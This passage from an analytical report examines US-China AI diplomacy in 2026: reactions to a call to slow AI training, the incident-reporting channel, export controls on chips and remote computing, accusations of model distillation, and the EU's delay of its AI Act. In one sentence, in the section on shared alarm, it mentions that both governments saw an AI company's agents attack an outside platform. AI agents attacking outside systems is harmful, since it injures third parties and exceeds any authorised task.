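The article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is weaker evidence of a reaction. It appeared that weekend in China Cyberspace, a magazine under China's internet regulator, and in it Chen accused certain countries of using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to technology. The Insider, a Russian news outlet summarising the Washington Post, connects the article to the slowdown call. But the article was published only a day after Amodei's essay, so it was probably written earlier and more likely shows what Chinese security officials already believed. Despite his distrust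 of Washington, Chen also called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Two replies from one spokesman

Guo Jiakun answered questions about the appeal on two consecutive days, and his answers differed. On 14 September a Reuters reporter mentioned both the slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translated the key phrase of Guo's reply as "fear-mongering". Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated it as "spreading threat narratives", which is closer to the Chinese. "Fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of AI's dangers, whereas "threat narratives" more naturally refers to descriptions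 of China as a threat. Many foreign headlines reported that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, but Guo had not commented on that proposal.

On 15 September a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to explain further and to assess risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. This time he said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against losing control of it, and he pointed to the safety framework China had published the day before. He also said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Guancha. He didn't repeat the charge of confrontation.

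Guo responded sharply to the question that accused China and mildly to the one about the technology. This fits the finding that citizens resist foreign requests partly because of what the requests reveal about a rival's aims. Two press answers are very little evidence, though, and the ministry had a night to prepare the second.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The first round of the new dialogue took place shortly before or during Xi's visit to Washington. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said that officials had held it within the latest round of economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, led by the Foreign Ministry for China and by the National Security Council and the State Department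 for the United States. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations could make it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but it could also allow a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, to disrupt the AI talks.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

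The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use superintelligence to mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If a government promised in a written agreement to report incidents involving "SI", a later official might apply the researchers' definition and conclude that the promise covered no existing system.

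The White House also said that Xi had agreed to use the new term. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American side's wording and that everyone could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed. Xinhua continued to use "AI".

Trump gave conflicting descriptions of the Chinese position. Before the summit he wrote that Beijing shared his wish to leave AI as it was, according to the Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents after Trump-Xi meet*. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. Xi's public remarks support neither version well. He said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, but did not ask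 either to stop.

### November: a speech, a summit and a missing round

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation, that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

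Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose and struck a single target by itself would violate the first version, but it might not violate the second if a general had approved the operation.

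The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it doesn't mention military decisions, and it describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. He didn't say what they would contain.

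| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control | The same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Next exchange "by November" | Next round in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Both will say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans must be involved | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

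The two accounts match on the nuclear statement and the incident channel, so these are the firmest terms. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more weapons than the one from Lima, but the evidence for it is an American official's television interview. If an American commander later accused China of breaking the understanding, China could reply that it had never published such a promise.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi did discuss AI. But Xinhua had spoken of a round of the dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials, and neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor Xinhua's quoted account mentions one. A separate political dialogue in Beijing on 12 November brought Communist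 Party officials together with American party, business and policy figures, according to UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026). Unless officials met without announcing it, the November exchange consisted only of the leaders' conversation.

### Did the demands harden Beijing?

The angry commentary in September suggests that they did, as does a remark by Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Shen said that China had learned to keep its promises to Washington step by step instead of all at once. According to the article, this gives Beijing leverage as pressure for tougher measures grows in Congress. Shen was describing the relationship in general, but pressure could also make Beijing slower to keep its promises on AI without changing its terms.

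Hardening does not explain the terms themselves well. In May, Chinese experts wanted a channel for communicating about incidents, exchanges on testing, and separate talks on chips. In September the governments agreed on the incident channel and kept chips out of their AI talks, and in November Bessent expected the exchanges on testing to take place. The May proposals therefore seem to have survived the quarrel and even the new chip limits that followed. But Beijing may privately have been willing to accept more in May than those experts suggested, so some hardening could have gone unnoticed.

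Any hardening would probably be greatest on the speed of training, the subject of Amodei's appeal, but the public record can't show whether it happened. Trump had rejected a slowdown too, so the two governments would not have agreed on a limit whatever Beijing thought. The record would be the same even if the Chinese leadership had been open to a limit on 11 September and completely opposed by the 15th.

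### Or did they make no difference?

The timing supports this view. The governments had planned the talks before Amodei's appeal, and Bloomberg reported on 31 August that they would probably take place before Xi's visit. Neither his appeal nor the condition China set on 30 August seems to have changed the schedule.

But the calendar doesn't explain why the governments wanted to talk in May after two years of silence. An effect may also take more than two weeks to appear. For example, Chinese state media told readers that a slowdown was an American scheme, which will matter only if Beijing someday wants to agree to one. Guo's second reply also counts somewhat against the no-difference view, because the Foreign Ministry had little reason to follow a rebuke with a careful statement about losing control of AI if the appeal had meant nothing to it.

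### Or did shared alarm outweigh them?

Fear of capable models explains the choice of subjects better than either alternative. Bessent wanted to keep such models from non-state actors, Chinese analysts cited Mythos, and both governments had seen an AI company's agents attack an outside platform. Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports that China's new safety framework warned that AI could make cyberattacks larger and more complex. Two governments with these worries might be expected to set up a channel for incidents.

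Alarmed governments might also be expected to name the contacts for the channel. Officials took four months to hold the first talks and had still not explained how the channel would work nearly two months after announcing it. Alarm can also push governments to compete. When Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier. Alarm over the models of 2026 also cannot explain the nuclear statement of 2024.

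The agreements reached in September do little to distinguish between these explanations, because a summit was already planned and some agreement to keep talking was likely in any case. Suppose someone first gave each explanation a one-in-three chance, treating them as alternatives although they can overlap. Suppose also that the chance of an agreement was 80 percent if the appeals had hardened Beijing, 90 percent if they had made no difference, and 95 percent if shared alarm had outweighed them. After seeing the agreement, that person should give the three explanations probabilities of 30, 34 and 36 percent.

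The content of the agreements suggests that they came from shared alarm, helped by terms that required almost no sacrifice. Trump and Xi had three summits in seven months and a trade truce to protect, so both needed something to announce. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted by Head Topics, thinks Beijing simply wanted to keep talking. A dialogue and a hotline served that aim without requiring any laboratory to change its work.

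## Pressure through chip controls and accusations of copying

Unlike a hotline, chip controls and barriers to copying change what laboratories can build. Washington used both in 2026 while negotiating with Beijing over AI, so its actions can help show whether such pressure changes the terms Beijing will accept or only slows Chinese companies down.

### The distillation dispute

American complaints about copying had been growing all year. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of it, the White House announced measures against it in April, and Bessent later suggested sanctions. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI, the American agencies for electronic spying, cyber defence and federal policing, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot,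 Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from American models since late 2024, some of them going through resellers to get around bans on Chinese users. They also said Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that surprised Silicon Valley in July. The agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it.

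The agencies seem to have been careless with some dates. They said DeepSeek did its copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This discrepancy makes the main charge easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it doesn't refute it.

The accusation also came without a demand. The agencies' main recommendations were that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence about them. Beijing had nothing to accept or refuse, so its reply the next day was mostly about what Washington might do next. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if Washington acted against Chinese companies "in the name of combating distillation". The offer of talks that accompanied this deterrent threat kept the planned dialogue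 on course.

The ministry also accused Washington of double standards and suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models, according to The Business Times. The charge of double standards has some substance. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company, xAI.

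Washington had apparently imposed no penalty explicitly for distillation by the end of November. The closest action came on 23 November, when the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American technology. One was Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. But the department cited the risk that these companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba said Apex had never done so, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

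Washington was already holding back before China made its threat, so its restraint doesn't show that the threat worked. An American government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the blacklist in 2025. The Commerce Department still hadn't listed them by June 2026 because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). The department added no one to the list between October 2025 and November 2026. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need, so Washington would have had reason to fear retaliation even if the ministry had said nothing about distillation.

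American companies did more to stop the copying than their government did. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to keep these safeguards whatever Beijing and Washington agree, so the safeguards give American diplomats little to bargain with.

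### Did an insult keep Nvidia's chips out of China?

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. The government reversed the decision in July. On 15 July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip. He said the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

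The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese leaders found this "insulting" and that three regulators responded by discouraging H20 purchases. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the internet regulator told the largest technology companies to stop placing new orders until it finished a security review. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* points out that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, which many Chinese regard as the start of a century of humiliation.

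Beijing had other reasons to act, although this looks like a clear case of public words backfiring. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning that someone might track the chips or switch them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that this was possible. The worry had some basis, because American officials were looking into location tracking as a way to catch smugglers, and members of Congress had proposed making it compulsory. Beijing's guidance was strictest for government and national security work, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Beijing had placed similar restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones in sensitive places. Wounded pride wouldn't explain why the guidance was stricter for government than for commercial users.

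Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers. Chinese regulators were already discouraging H20 purchases in September 2024, ten months before Lutnick's interview. According to Taipei Times (2024), they wanted to help domestic chipmakers and prepare Chinese companies for further American restrictions. Beijing had also introduced energy efficiency standards that the H20 didn't meet and told data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers.

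| Possible motive | Evidence for it | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Offence at Lutnick's remarks | Regulators stepped up the pressure within weeks | The guidance of 2024 |
| Security worries | The summons to Nvidia; stricter guidance for government work | The request to avoid all Nvidia chips |
| A domestic chip industry | The guidance of 2024; the quota for Chinese chips | The stricter guidance for government work |

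The timing is weaker evidence that Lutnick's remarks caused offence than it first appears. Nvidia couldn't sell the H20 in China between April and July, so regulators had no new sales to discourage. They would probably have acted soon after sales resumed even if Lutnick had said nothing. His remarks may have made them act faster or more harshly, but the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for this.

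Lutnick could also have influenced Chinese officials who took no offence. He said that Washington wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips". Officials who heard this learned that buying the H20 would serve an American plan to keep China dependent. Chinese citizens in the survey experiments similarly turned against a policy once they learned that a rival wanted it. A politer explanation of the plan would have given Beijing the same reason to discourage purchases.

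Washington also got little diplomatic credit for lifting the ban. American officials described the H20 sales as part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare earth magnets, but Beijing said publicly that the sales were not part of any agreement. If it had not asked for the chips, it had no reason to give anything in return.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The Commerce Department set conditions the next month. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, the chips had to pass tests in the United States, and Washington would collect 25 percent.

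By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any, because buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to The Standard's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. Trump said after his Beijing summit that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*).

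Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it had stopped shipping them by 17 November. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission yet to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

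Chinese companies plainly wanted more chips. Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* reports that a server with eight H200s sold for about $900,000 in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies also ordered about 6 million of a less powerful Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, worth some $70 billion (The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*). Sixteen months after the July 2025 insult, Beijing was still holding back chips that its own companies wanted. A plan to protect domestic chipmakers can explain that much better than the insult can.

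During the H20 dispute, Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, thought Beijing was reserving enough of the market to absorb everything Huawei could make, while allowing purchases of American chips to meet the remaining demand. Under that plan, if Chinese companies needed 100 chips and Huawei could supply 40, Beijing would admit at most 60 American ones. An American offer of 100 would be worth no more to Beijing than an offer of 60, and the offer's value would fall as Huawei's output grew.

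Beijing is therefore causing part of its own chip shortage, which suggests that it is determined to become technologically independent. It also suggests that chips of this class would be a weak incentive for China to make concessions on AI safety. More advanced chips, or the machines to make them, might be worth far more to Beijing.

### The November limits on rented computing

Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already has such chips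 also needs permission to start renting more than the limit to a Chinese company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

The timing seems to have had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, Trump conceded that Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid "a blow-up with China". The Commerce Department's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this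 wording as a sign that the agencies were divided.

Washington announced the limits as a way to close a gap in its export controls, and it did not say what China could do to have them lifted. A penalty that applies whether or not a rival complies can weaken the rival, but it gives the rival no reason to concede.

Beijing replied on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", and again asked for consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The limits took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The warm reception doesn't show that Beijing had accepted the limits, because it had good reason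 to wait before retaliating. The leaders expected to meet again in December, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

### Four views of leverage

Analysts disagreed during 2026 about whether such pressure helps. McGuire argued for as much of it as possible in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander replied in a July article for Brookings. Singer wrote *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, and Xiao gave a Chinese view in September. All of them want the two governments to talk about AI risks, and none proposes easing chip controls to get an agreement, but they disagree about what would move Beijing.

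| | What would move Beijing | What to do about chip controls | What would count against this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Fear of a growing American lead | Tighten them | Tighter controls don't widen the lead, or they do and Beijing still refuses limits |
| Brookings | Its own interest in safer AI | Keep them out of the talks | Beijing recognises a risk but skips the precaution for fear of falling behind |
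| Singer | Its own interest in containing extreme risks | Don't trade them for safety promises | Beijing won't cooperate on extreme risks unless it gets chips |
| Xiao | Enough mutual confidence for experts to work together | Add none just before talks | Talks go equally well whether or not new controls precede them |

McGuire put the American lead at eight months in the spring of 2026 and thought much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies that year, so it depended heavily on American chips. He named four ways China still got around the controls: buying permitted chips, renting computing power, smuggling, and making chips with American equipment. The November limits mainly target renting, so they are a partial test of his plan. If Chinese developers keep pace through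 2027 anyway, his estimate of American leverage was too high.

But a wider lead wouldn't make American promises more believable. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, so Washington couldn't offer to relax them. Beijing's only reward for restraint would be limits on American AI. He expects China to comply because it would fear being caught and punished by a stronger United States, but Beijing would have no assurance that the United States would comply too.

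MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire is wrong to treat the dialogue as arms control. They want officials and technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, with neither government making its precautions depend on the other's. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. As they read it, each government already wanted humans in control and negotiated only when and how to say so. They also would not press China on its preference for releasing its models openly, because Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold its companies back.

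Sharing information about safety needs no leverage, but it can only produce precautions that each country would take alone. Suppose a safety test is worth 10 units to China and delays each model by a week, a loss of 4 units. China would adopt the test without any agreement once its experts knew how to run it. But if a longer test is worth 10 and the delay would lose China 15 unless American companies accepted the same delay, sharing information won't be enough, and the two governments would need the kind of mutual commitment that MacCarthy and Schonander want to postpone.

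Singer argues against "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. He thinks China already has its own reasons to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed tests for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's. If so, Washington doesn't need to ease its controls to get cooperation that Beijing wants anyway.

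The trade would also be risky for Washington because it can't take chips back once it has delivered them. Suppose the delivery would harm American interests by 20 units and a safety promise would be worth 30 if China kept it. Washington should then agree only if it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to keep the promise. It could reduce the risk by delivering the chips in ten batches and stopping if China broke the promise, which would put only 2 units at stake each time. But this works only if Washington can detect a broken promise before it sends the next batch.

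Rented computing power would be safer to trade than chips, because Washington could license it for a few months at a time. But it would leave Chinese companies dependent on Washington's goodwill, which Lutnick said he wanted and Beijing has been trying to avoid. Such a deal might suit Moonshot better than it would suit the Chinese government.

Xiao thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical. He suggests starting with designated emergency contacts and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. He also wants scientists to be able to meet without endangering their careers. He thinks new sanctions erode the trust these steps depend on.

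The events after Xiao's article count against the strongest version of this view. The American agencies accused the six companies about two weeks before the September talks, and the November chip limits came three days before a cordial summit, yet both meetings went ahead. But little technical work has visibly followed, so restrictions may do more harm to the exchanges Xiao cares about than to meetings between presidents. The evidence for this is weak, because technical work can also stall for ordinary bureaucratic reasons.

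### What the penalties changed

The penalties have probably slowed some Chinese developers. Unnamed people told The Business Times that the new limits could delay the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. The model was designed with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve in the worst case, where it loses all its overseas computing power.

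But the penalties haven't stopped Chinese companies from making strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 almost four years after Washington began restricting advanced chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models about three to four times its size. Beijing also caused some of the slowdown itself by keeping out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

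An effect on China's bargaining position over AI safety is harder to find. The terms the two governments agreed in September and November resemble what Chinese experts had already favoured in May, so there is no sign that the penalties gained or lost a concession. On chips, Beijing's position has hardened, and it is now less willing to accept any arrangement that leaves its companies dependent on American suppliers. American restrictions contributed to this, since preparing for more of them was one of the regulators' stated aims in 2024. But Beijing also wanted its own chip industry for other reasons, and Lutnick's remarks probably added only a little.

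A longer delay for Chinese developers could still make Beijing more or less willing to accept limits on training, depending on what Washington proposed. If both countries had to freeze their AI at its current level, a wider gap would make the agreement worse for China. But if they agreed not to go beyond the level American labs had already reached, Chinese labs could keep improving until they caught up. A wider gap would then make the agreement more attractive to Beijing, and probably harder for an American president to sign.

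## When the United States and the European Union are the targets

In September 2026, China condemned an American appeal over AI, then agreed to modest terms with the United States within two weeks. Foreign governments also press the United States and the European Union to change their AI policies. The American and European responses can show whether this mix of public refusal and limited agreement is unique to China.

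### China's protests against chip controls

China has protested against American technology limits for years, sometimes with threats and sometimes politely. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, was polite after the September summit. In an interview published on 30 September, he urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and pointed out that a Chinese open model had helped stop the attack on Hugging Face (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

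The dates alone don't establish that Xie's appeal backfired. Concern about chip smuggling may also have influenced the rule's timing, since Megaspeed was suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the chip limits.

The scandal doesn't fully explain the rule, because Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for some time. They lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department described the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Some officials had probably wanted such a rule already, and the scandal weakened anyone who would have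 opposed it.

American policy has also moved in the direction China wanted. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in autumn 2025, a one-year deal partly rolled back trade and technology controls. American chipmakers have since received permission to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips. Even on the day of the November rule, Trump said selling such chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

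China was protesting both when Washington loosened its controls and when it tightened them, so the protests can't explain the difference. China's control of rare earths and Nvidia's lobbying are better explanations for the loosening.

### Calls for global AI rules

China has also called for international AI rules that would apply to everyone. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In February 2025, it also refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, though China and dozens of other countries signed it.

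The appeals became more frequent in 2026. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July. Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports. Neither the United States nor China signed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the two countries to begin a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

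Trump told the assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He gave much the same answer at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" and that he would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology (News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

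Washington had therefore already taken its position when the appeals came. They didn't soften it, and there is little sign that they hardened it, though a government that already rejects all global rules has little room to harden its position. Trump's tone even became slightly milder. At the UN he had compared warnings about AI to failed predictions about the climate, but in Shenzhen he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He may have been milder only because he was Xi's guest.

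Trump's main stated reason was competition. Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his UN speech. An official who thinks this way will suspect any rule that China proposes, just as British survey respondents who feared China became less sympathetic when Beijing explained what it wanted. China also passed up a chance to ease that suspicion by not signing the September appeal for binding measures.

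Yet Trump agreed to an incident channel with China within days of his UN speech, and reached an understanding with Xi about military AI on the day of the Shenzhen speech. China's official account of Shenzhen says he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Much like Beijing before it, Washington rejected a broad public appeal but accepted narrow terms that required little of it. A direct arrangement with China was also easier to defend to American voters than a global body, because it gave no outside regulator authority over the United States.

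European officials now seem to expect more from American voters than from further appeals to Trump. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports this, citing the Financial Times.

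### American pressure on Europe

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The act sets separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or border control. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. He criticised European digital laws and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

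In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In June 2026 he threatened 100 percent tariffs on European countries that introduced new digital taxes on American companies. The Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, answered that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. It also promised a swift response if Trump carried out his threat, according to WAM's *European Commission vows response to any new tariffs* (2026).

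According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, Trump said the new tariffs would override any trade agreement with the country concerned. This may have made the threat more believable, but it also gave other governments less reason to make concessions for a trade deal.

The June exchange was about taxes, which member states impose, so the Commission could sound firm without giving up a policy of its own. Its response on AI rules is a harder test, because by then it had already proposed delaying part of the AI Act.

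### What Europe postponed

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The table lists the main changes and is based on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

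| Subject | What the amendment did | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | American and European companies |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts | Postponed the duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Mainly manufacturers |
| Machinery | Left most of the rules to a separate machinery law | Machine makers, many of them German |
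| Marking AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market four more months | American and European companies |
| General-purpose models | Kept the developers' duties and widened the EU AI Office's supervision | No developer |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | Banned it | No developer |

The changes don't look much like a concession to Washington. If European officials had mainly wanted to please Trump, they would have had good reason to relax the rules on general-purpose models, because American companies lead that field. Instead, the amendment gave more power to the office that enforces those rules, which are the ones that matter most for frontier AI.

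The Commission also kept using its powers, asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about incidents involving their models. But weak enforcement would also be a concession, and harder to detect than an amendment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit and that the German lawmaker Axel Voss has complained that enforcement falls short of what he would like. The staff shortage could be due to budgets, so it isn't good evidence that Brussels gave in.

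### Did American pressure cause the delay?

The strongest alternative explanation is that Europe wasn't ready. The detailed technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. Lawmakers gave these reasons in the amendment. Governments don't usually write into law that they have yielded to a threat, so their stated reasons deserve some suspicion. But the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich also thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

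European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 dozens of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, but proposed the delay four months later. Shortly before the deal in May 2026, the heads of companies including ASML, Siemens and SAP warned that Europe risked regulating itself out of the AI race, as The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports. That warning came too late to have caused the proposal, but it may have helped the deal pass.

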